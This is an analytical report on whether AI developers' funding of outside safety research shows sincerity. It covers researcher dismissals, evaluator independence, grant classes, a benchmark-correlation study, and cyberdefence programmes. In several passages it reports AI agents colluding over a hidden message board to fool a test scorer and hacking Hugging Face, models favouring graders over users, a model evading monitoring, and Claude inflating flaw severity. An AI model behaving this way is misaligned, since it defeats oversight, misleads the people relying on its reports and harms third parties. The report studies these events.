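In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were staff rather than grantees, but the case is relevant to grantees because outside evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

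The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had dealt with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. He said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

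Outsiders can't tell from the two statements whether OpenAI was enforcing its confidentiality rules evenly or punishing frankness, because it would describe the dismissals the same way in either case. OpenAI did not say what the researchers had shared. It could narrow the dispute by letting an independent lawyer check whether the rule existed in writing and whether the company had dismissed other people for similar breaches. Until something like that happens, other employees have to guess what they may tell an evaluator, and cautious ones will say less. The researchers said they feared this, and it could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct.

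OpenAI invited METR back. METR published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, and in November the company agreed to let it look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). Apollo also returned, even though its earlier joint work with OpenAI had reached the uncomfortable conclusion that, as such training goes on, models can increasingly favour whatever seems likely to satisfy a grader over what users asked for. These are real examples of renewal after criticism, but dropping METR at that time would have looked terrible, and OpenAI presented the programme as part of keeping its commitments to the White House.

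### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In July 2024 one of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. These terms put less pressure on employees than OpenAI's exit terms because they applied to severance pay, not to shares that employees had already earned. Anthropic said it had since changed its standard agreement and would not enforce the old promises against people who raised safety concerns. It has also let outsiders examine a sensitive subject, how much it uses AI to speed up its own development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes their report, which led to calls for new regulation. If Anthropic invited those evaluators back, that would be good evidence that it handles renewals fairly, but the report appeared only in November.

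Google's best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team and left in December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files out of the company, which it said broke its code of conduct. As at OpenAI, the official reason was breaking a rule about information, and outsiders couldn't see enough to judge it.

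Something similar happened in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank that had received millions of dollars from Google and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. One of its researchers, Barry Lynn, publicly praised the European Union for fining Google, and about two months later the think tank parted ways with his whole team. Google denied threatening to cut its funding, and New America said Lynn had not been open with colleagues. Even on their account, the case is a reason not to rely on the contract alone, because a think tank's managers can remove a critic to protect the next grant without the funder asking them to.

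For people who study a company's products, losing access can be as bad as losing a grant. Meta's clearest case involves researchers it didn't fund. In 2021, when the company was still called Facebook, it disabled the accounts of a New York University team studying political advertising on its network. Facebook said that the team's methods broke its rules and that it had to act under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order allowed for research in the public interest.

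The record is therefore mixed at all four companies, and none has a clearly better one. OpenAI has the most reported disputes, but it has also had the most public attention recently, and unreported disputes don't appear in any comparison.

### Refusing the money

An evaluator can protect its independence by taking no money from the companies it evaluates. METR relies on charitable foundations, individual donors and some government money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. The policy used to be looser. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a forum post about METR's fundraising, said that METR would take donations from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

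The stricter rule is expensive for METR, because it turns away donations from employees of the companies it competes with for staff. The refusal is therefore fairly convincing evidence of METR's independence, but not of the companies' sincerity, since the companies give nothing up.

METR does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which is in-kind support, and it needs their permission to see anything secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes how this dependence affected an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own non-public information, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

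METR also let each company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether any company besides the four participants began and then withdrew. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough to its main conclusions. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Refusing payment evidently doesn't solve this problem, because the company can still withdraw access. A law requiring developers to admit qualified evaluators would do more to solve it.

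### Pooled funds, long grants and outside panels

A second protection is to route the company's money through an intermediary. The UK's Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute, pools money for research on keeping AI systems under human control. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the project alongside Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and other technology companies.

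Pooling protects critics from retaliation by a funder. Suppose Dunmore supplies $5 million of a $50 million pool, and a university group with a $1 million grant from the pool publishes something damaging about Dunmore. If Dunmore had funded the group directly, it could have ended the whole grant. As a member of the pool, it can only withdraw its own $5 million. If the managers spread the loss evenly, the critic loses $100,000 and dozens of uninvolved research groups lose money as well, which Dunmore would have a hard time explaining in public.

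How well a pooled fund protects critics depends on who runs it. The developers' industry body runs the AI Safety Fund, so the companies could in principle agree to avoid funding a critic. The Health Effects Institute had a stronger arrangement because its second funder was a regulator. A government is a better manager than an industry body, but it isn't neutral. It may want AI companies to invest in the country or to let its evaluators test their models, so it might hesitate to fund their harshest critics.

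Long grants help because a group with five years of guaranteed money can criticise its funder in the first year and worry about renewal much later. But if the contract allows the funder to end it without a reason on 15 days' notice, as Coca-Cola's did in South Carolina, the group never has more than 15 days of security, even if the announcement promised five years.

An outside selection panel protects critics if the funder can't overrule it. OpenAI's nonprofit commission included respected independent people, such as the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. But it only gave advice and disbanded after its report, so a grantee in dispute with OpenAI couldn't appeal to it now.

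### Who controls the OpenAI Foundation?

The foundation can't be relied on to protect its recipients from the company, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published in autumn 2026, names Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter as the two exceptions. A recipient that criticises OpenAI's products is therefore criticising something that most of its funder's directors are responsible for.

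The legal terms come from an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in October 2025. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that an 18-month investigation had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and make safety a priority. Ebrahim summarises the main concessions in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. The foundation appoints every member of the company's board. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its finances. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a product.

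These are considerable powers, but Ebrahim finds it hard to see how directors who sit on both boards can oversee themselves. The committee also matters to outside critics, because Transluce can appeal to it if OpenAI redacts too much, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings. *OpenAI Report Card* cites doubts about whether the foundation has given the committee enough staff.

The agreement also required one more director from outside the company within a year, and Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined in September 2026. The critics said OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not the intent, and suggested that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face break-in. That seems harsh, since OpenAI appointed a director with relevant expertise about six weeks before the deadline. Their complaint about the overlap between the boards is stronger,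 because in July the foundation appointed two more directors, both from banking and finance, and put both on the company's board too.

Before the report card came out, OpenAI defended this structure in general terms by saying that the foundation can give more as the company grows. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about the size of the grants, but tying the foundation's wealth to the company's value makes the independence problem worse. If a grantee's research knocked 1% off OpenAI's value, the foundation would lose roughly $1.7 billion on paper, about 13 times the resilience grants it was finalising, and even a foundation board that shared no members with the company's would notice the loss.

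Other charities have separated the two interests more fully. When Health Net, a Californian health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to another nonprofit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns companies but has a fully independent board. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition wants the OpenAI Foundation to spread its wealth over other investments, mainly to protect it against a fall in AI share prices. The foundation would then also lose less money if somebody it funded caused such a fall.

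### Counting renewals after criticism

The best practical test of fair renewal would compare what happens to critics with what happens to everyone else:

renewal ratio = share of critics renewed ÷ share of other recipients renewed

A ratio near 1 means that criticism made little difference. Before looking at who got more money, an observer should decide what counts as criticism, for instance a signed public statement or a published finding that the company disputes. The count should include every recipient whose grant ended, because a critic who expects a refusal may not apply again.

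Suppose Dunmore and its sincere rival, Larkfield, each have 40 recipients, ten of whom have criticised the company that funds them. Both companies renew 20 of the other 30, but Larkfield renews six of its critics and Dunmore only two. The ratio of the critics' renewal rate to the others' is therefore 0.9 at Larkfield and 0.3 at Dunmore. If Dunmore had picked its 22 renewals at random, two or fewer critics would have been among them only about 1.3% of the time. Small programmes can't support such a firm conclusion. If a programme with 16 recipients renews one of its four critics and eight of the other 12, the ratio is less than 0.4, but random selection would renew one critic or none 19% of the time.

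OpenAI's community funds could already supply some of the data, since the foundation publishes its lists of recipients and many coalition members are easy to identify. But so few grantees returned in 2026 that the data would reveal little about bias against critics. If 5% of all recipients returned and five of the original recipients were coalition critics, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five returned, even without bias.

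A funder can also score well by renewing only gentle critics, so the seriousness of the criticism matters. A complaint that the funder should give more grants shouldn't count for as much as published evidence that could delay a product. A funder whose recipients never criticise it has no ratio. Their silence isn't surprising if it funds only food banks. But if it funds 30 laboratories that test its models and none has published anything the funder disputes for several years, the most likely explanations are that it chose friendly laboratories or that they are afraid of losing their money.

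The measure has one advantage over most signals that companies could learn to manipulate, because a funder that renews funding for serious critics only to improve its score still pays for their work to continue.

Embedded assessors are few and often unpaid, so an observer can track individual cases instead, recording whether the company invited the same group back within a year of each unfavourable report and offered the same access. The access matters as much as the invitation, because a company can punish a critic by inviting it back and showing it less. Transluce has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, and it expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. If Transluce's first report is critical, it will be worth comparing the access OpenAI gives it for the second assessment with what it had for the first.

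## Does the funded work examine the funder's own products?

Some funded work does examine the funder's own products, but most of the money that outsiders can trace goes to other work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let outside groups test their models, usually by giving them free access instead of cash. The larger sums that OpenAI and its foundation have announced go mainly to work that couldn't reveal faults in OpenAI's models, or to recipients whose names aren't public. A programme's title is a poor guide to what it examines, as "tobacco and health" was for the cigarette makers' research council. A better test is to ask what a project's worst possible result would be, and whose product it would concern.

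### Four classes of funded work

| Class | What the work does | Example | Whom a bad result would embarrass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tests | Looks for faults in the funder's own models | METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents | The funder |
| General model research | Studies how AI models behave, whoever made them | AI Safety Fund grants | AI developers in general |
| Outside defences | Protects people from harm, whatever its source | OpenAI's original cybersecurity grants | Hardly anyone |
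| Product deployment | Uses the funder's product as a tool | OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | The funder, if the tool works badly |

General model research is less risky for a funder than tests of its own products. The Frontier Model Forum says the AI Safety Fund aims partly to enable independent, standardised evaluations of models' capabilities and safety. If a grantee showed that every developer's models deceive users in some situation, the finding would embarrass all the funders, but none would lose customers to the others.

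Outside defences carry almost no such risk. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing for applicants, describes $1 million in grants for projects such as automating the response to a hack or writing secure software. A hospital that recovers faster from an attack benefits whether the attacker used ChatGPT, a rival's model or no AI.

Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is product deployment. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model, for approved developers of tools against biological threats. The support is free use of the model, according to OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. One early recipient, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens synthetic DNA orders by what the sequence would do, which could catch dangerous designs nobody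 has seen before. OpenAI also gave access to research institutions. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to screen mutant enzymes, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is trying to speed up vaccine development.

This work could do a lot of good. If Fourth Eon stops a dangerous order, that is useful no matter which company's AI helped to design the sequence. But in every use that OpenAI lists, the model is a tool, so the most likely bad result is that it doesn't help much. OpenAI also gains users and good publicity for its product. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan that extends the programme, OpenAI expects partners to produce evidence about how advanced AI "can strengthen biological resilience" and to inform safeguards and evaluations. The first aim more or less assumes that AI can strengthen resilience, but the work on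 safeguards could reveal a fault, for instance if a screening firm found that the model was good at disguising dangerous sequences.

Deploying the funder's products can still produce a commercially unwelcome result. In Vox's *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI* (2026), Catherine Bracy, founder of the nonprofit Tech Equity, asked what would happen if research funded by the OpenAI Foundation found that Anthropic's models were better at drug discovery. A funder that let recipients publish such comparisons would take a real risk, but not one related to safety.

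Programmes can move between classes without changing their names. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was refocusing its cybersecurity grants on "large-scale deployment of our models", according to Grantable. The $1 billion cyberdefence programme of September 2026 belongs mostly in the same class, because it consists largely of access to OpenAI's tools.

### The OpenAI Foundation's four resilience areas

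Zaremba's essay of June 2026 gives enough detail to sort the foundation's plans, though not its grants.

| Area | What the foundation plans to fund | Main class | Could it embarrass OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Early detection, protective equipment, air cleaning, medical countermeasures | Outside defences | Hardly |
| Cyberattacks | Security for important organisations with few resources | Outside defences | Hardly |
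| AI model safety | Independent evaluators, public infrastructure to check models in use, alignment research | General model research, perhaps product tests | Yes, if evaluators test OpenAI's models |
| Young people | Independent research on learning, development and human connection | General model research | Yes, if it covers ChatGPT |

The third row matters most. In an earlier outline, Taylor also promised support for "independent testing and evaluations" and for stronger industry standards. Neither document mentions any plan to test OpenAI's models in particular. Both descriptions would cover a grant for better testing methods, or one to a laboratory that tests only models anyone can download.

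A rough measure of how much risk a funder takes is:

exposed share = money for work that could reveal faults in the funder's products ÷ all the money

The exposed share of the resilience programme could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the foundation hadn't said how it would divide the $130 million among the four areas. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still directed readers to the June essay, and none of the six recent posts it displayed was about resilience grants. If each area received a quarter of the money, the exposed share would be at most 50%, or $65 million. The part that tests OpenAI's own models would be smaller and could be zero.

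Counting the foundation's other known funding lowers the figure. Its health and community grants aren't meant to find out whether ChatGPT is safe, and neither is a $50 million partnership, announced by the Rockefeller Foundation, to help cities use advanced AI in public services. Without the Rockefeller partnership, whose cost the two foundations may share, the programmes announced in 2026 total about $655 million, and $65 million is 10% of that.

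That total includes the $250 million for research on "economic futures" that Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. If we count this as exposed too, because it could show that AI is destroying jobs, the share rises from 10% to 48%. The broader count seems too generous for judging safety funding, since bad news about jobs would affect the whole industry and wouldn't identify a fault in any one model. But such research could still hurt OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report of that accusation, which concerns the company's own economists. Their manager reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. If the accusation is right, the company evidently thinks such findings can hurt it.

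OpenAI has also directly funded one small piece of general model research. The $2 million it promised in November 2026 supports a scientific network that is developing ways to measure AI's risks and benefits for children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the research teams control their conclusions, and negative or inconclusive results will be published. The work would test one of OpenAI's own products if someone in the network applied the new measures to ChatGPT.

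### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google both helped to start the AI Safety Fund, so they share the credit for its general model research. METR also lists both among the five developers that have provided access to their models, which supports product tests in kind.

Nobody has published a price for that access, so an exposed share for Anthropic or Google would be a guess. Like OpenAI, both companies support product tests more visibly with access than with cash. Bracy told Vox that Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gives money to "innocuous groups" and never undercuts Google's priorities. Bracy offered no list of grants to support this claim, but anyone who had one could check it by sorting the grants into the four classes.

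### Fire, electricity and AI

Critics can object to outside defences even when the work is good. If the makers of a risky product pay mainly to protect society from it, the public may start asking whether society is prepared instead of whether the product should be on sale. After an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, an inquiry might focus on why hospitals lacked air filters and spend little time on why a chatbot had answered the attacker's questions.

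Critics can point to Zaremba's comparison of AI with fire and electricity. In the essay, Zaremba argues that such technologies spread quickly and cause harm before institutions catch up. Fire burned down cities until people built hydrants, founded fire departments and wrote building codes. Workers and bystanders were electrocuted until there were insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. Zaremba was blunter in the interview with Heath: "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." Heath thought the word "resilience" implied that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable, something for people to withstand.

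The comparison with fire is weak here because developers train their models and can change how they behave, while nobody designs fire. Electricity is a better comparison, but it supports the critics at least as much as Zaremba. Insulated wires and circuit breakers are changes to the product and its installation, and Underwriters Laboratories tests products that companies want to sell. An AI programme modelled on electrical safety would spend a good deal on product tests.

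Zaremba doesn't deny this. The essay describes alignment as critical and central to the foundation's work, and calls for independent institutions to evaluate models. It argues that safe models aren't enough, because a technology used everywhere has effects that its makers can't control. That is surely true of jobs, Zaremba's example in the interview. The critics' objection is therefore about how the funding is divided, and we can't settle it until the foundation publishes its grants.

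The best reply to the critics is that many defences work no matter who built the AI. Even if OpenAI made its models perfectly safe, an attacker could use another developer's model, or a downloaded one with its safeguards removed, and hospitals would still need to detect any resulting outbreak. Zaremba wants to prioritise defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, which would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.

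Markets also tend to underfund such defences. Suppose a detection network costs $10 million and would save 1,000 hospitals $50,000 each. The total saving is $50 million, but no hospital will pay $10 million to save $50,000, and each would like the others to pay. Mahajan and Trefethen similarly argue that some of the foundation's health datasets might never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Zaremba says that large companies can afford their own cybersecurity, so the foundation expects to concentrate on important organisations that can't.

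This reply succeeds as a defence of the work, but it doesn't make the work better evidence of sincerity, because an insincere Dunmore could also pay for the network. A funder that wants to answer the critics could keep paying for the network and also fund tests of its own products.

### How the "Safetywashing" study measured ability

Even a test of the funder's own products can be harmless to the funder if its models are bound to score higher as they become more capable. Ren and colleagues measured this problem in 2024.

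They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that each test had an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results:

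capability score = (weight 1 × result 1) + (weight 2 × result 2) + … + (weight 12 × result 12)

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next, they oriented each safety benchmark so that higher scores meant safer models, and compared it with the capability scores using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rankings. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the correlation is 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%. They also compared the safety scores with the computing power used for training, for the 21 models where they could estimate it, and mostly got similar results.

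| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
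| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so researchers learned little from the top five benchmarks that they wouldn't have learned from an ability test. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean the more capable models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure ability, while tests of how models behave may not.

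Small choices could reverse the result. One common measure of how well a language model's confidence matches how often it is right had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 20.1%. A bias benchmark included unambiguous questions only for contrast with the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported its models' results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure. Those results had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

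A high correlation in this study doesn't show that a benchmark is useless, since more capable models may really be safer in some respects. A benchmark also needs more than a low correlation to be good. The verdict on GPQA seems a bit harsh, because its designers meant it for experiments on whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do, and a model's unaided score doesn't measure that. The models in the study are also old, and a pattern found across tiny and large models may not hold among the leading models of 2026.

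When judging a funder, whether scores on a test would rise anyway matters more than the test's label. If Larkfield and Dunmore each pay for a new test of misconceptions, both can expect their next models to do better on it without any safety research. A test of sycophancy would have been riskier to fund in 2024, because the next model might well have done worse.

### What the companies' own researchers published

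Companies' safety papers also indicate what they choose to examine. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the single category that fits it best.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
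| Understanding models' inner workings | 19 | 24% |
| Reliability on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Models that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misbehaving models, built for study | 1 | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0 | 0% |

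The largest category also has the clearest commercial use, since training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful as well as less offensive. The four topics most directly about dangerous abilities or bad behaviour (tests for dangerous abilities, power-seeking, honesty and deliberately misbehaving models) account for 16 papers, or 20%.

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected three neglected topics to stay neglected without outside money: deliberately misbehaving models, safety by design, and interactions between AI systems. The counts are a rough guide because they leave out unpublished work, which companies may have good reasons to keep secret, and treat a short paper and a two-year project alike.

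Events in 2026 have made both studies outdated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to work together on fooling the automated scorer of a hacking test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Interactions between AI systems, which none of the 80 papers covered, had become a practical danger. A good benchmark score, which in 2024 might only have meant that a model was capable, could by 2026 also mean that it had cheated.

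The companies' attention has shifted too. METR's *Why donate?* explains that the pilot assessment for its Frontier Risk Report was about the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies that built them, which is close to the other topic that had no papers.

### Tests a company would run anyway

Companies have good commercial reasons to test their own models. Suppose Dunmore is about to release a model with a 10% chance of a public failure that would cost it $200 million. Testing costs $5 million and cuts the chance to 2%. The expected loss falls from $20 million to $4 million, so Dunmore gains $11 million by testing even if it cares nothing about safety. We would therefore expect both sincere and insincere developers to have large internal testing budgets.

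Publishing the results is more informative, but the company still chooses which results to publish. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology, with added safeguards against misuse. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting publicly on an unfavourable result about its own product. But the result also implied that the product was very capable, which could appeal to customers, whereas a report that a model deceives its users would have no such benefit.

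Outside testing with a right to publish is the stronger signal, because people outside the company look for faults and have at least some say in whether to reveal them.

### Findings against the funder

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the clearest recent case. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and generous limits on model use. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day they published their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

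OpenAI contributed access, computing power and staff time to the work, but no money. The finding is more credible because OpenAI didn't pay for it, but we also learn less about OpenAI, which risked its reputation and spent little.

The terms also limited that risk. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also adjusted the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

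METR has since described what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists complete transcripts, interviews with staff, automated searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. Ideally, investigators could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. This would show why the agents misbehaved and might point to a decision somebody at the company made.

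OpenAI also had little choice by August. The break-in was public, and keeping outsiders away would have looked terrible, so many insincere developers would have let them in too. To illustrate with invented percentages, if 60% of sincere developers and 40% of insincere ones would admit investigators after a public accident, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If 30% and 5% would do so with no accident to explain, the ratio is 6. METR's pilot assessment covered February and March 2026, before the break-in, so taking part in it is better evidence of sincerity for all four companies, even though each could withdraw without public notice. OpenAI also helped outsiders reach an awkward conclusion about its own methods in its joint research with Apollo on models that learn to please a grader.

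A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum copy of the Hugging Face report, criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. That is a demanding standard for a voluntary arrangement, and the investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. But an airline can't limit crash investigators to six days or exclude part of the flight from their investigation.

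## What do the signals show when applied together to one programme?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each started a large programme that gives defenders AI tools for finding flaws in software. Neither programme looks for faults in its funder's own models, so both score badly on that signal. To judge them fairly, an observer also has to score the other four signals and combine the results carefully, because one decision by a company can affect several scores.

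### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion programme to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's set of AI tools for cyberdefence. Daybreak Blue uses the company's ordinary models, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

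OpenAI didn't give a cash amount. In one part of its announcement, OpenAI said the $1 billion covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, but in another it described the sum as subsidised access alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* calls it credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months, by early March 2027.

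"Subsidised" needn't mean free. A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offered American government bodies Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price and Daybreak Red at full price. The $1 billion is partly for state and local governments, but OpenAI didn't say whether the discounts count towards it. Suppose recipients use $1 billion of Daybreak at list price, and serving them costs 57 cents per dollar, the average in OpenAI's 2025 accounts. The programme would cost OpenAI $570 million if recipients paid nothing, but $70 million if they paid half price, because OpenAI would receive $500 million from them.

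The choice of recipients is sensible. OpenAI gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone can use). Many of them have old systems and few security staff, which may also make it hard for them to use so much Daybreak. If 10,000 organisations took part, each would have to use $100,000 of it in six months. Axios points out that many also need workers who understand the physical equipment they are protecting. OpenAI is trying to help with this through a training pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares warnings about cyberattacks among public bodies.

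The $1 billion is a pledge in the terms used so far, and no utility can count on the money yet. According to the form on OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, expressing interest doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding, access or a timeline.

A little evidence of delivery predates the launch. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. It reported that teams used this support to find and repair flaws while the water kept running. Later in September, OpenAI extended Daybreak to Ukraine for civilian defence. But the company does not appear to have published a list of recipients or a running total for the $1 billion. By 5 December, half of the six months had passed, so at an even pace recipients would have used about $500 million.

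The timing looks bad. OpenAI announced the programme on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, which it admitted could sometimes try to evade human monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, and The Straits Times noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The shared date could be innocent, since a company that releases a stronger model should arguably help defenders on the same day. More than 150 organisations had also called for urgent action on cyberdefence the week before, but OpenAI was one of them, so the call isn't independent of the company's plans.

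### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and reported $4 million in cash donations. Cash made up 3.8% of the $104 million headline total. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains widely used free software. The $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation, whose announcement, *Introducing Project Glasswing*, gives the same amounts.

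Outsiders can value these credits more easily than OpenAI's, because Anthropic published what it charges once the credits run out. The price is $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At those rates, $100 million would pay for reading 4 trillion tokens or writing 800 billion. But Anthropic set no deadline for using the credits, and it doesn't appear to have published how much its partners used.

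The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, all of which could have paid for the model, so a critic could fairly call this a free trial for big customers. But a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software can expose a huge number of people, so a sincere funder might well have started with the same companies. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

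Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and delivered one after 45. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, for example, had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

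The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. People, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The company explained that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for repairs, that some repairs go unannounced, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down.

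The security expert Bruce Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security. He objects that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. The second complaint is only partly fair, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

Anthropic published a ledger of its findings, which let an outsider check its claims. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined it after about five months for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421. Claude had also overstated how serious the flaws were. Where the ledger had ratings from both Claude and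 the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

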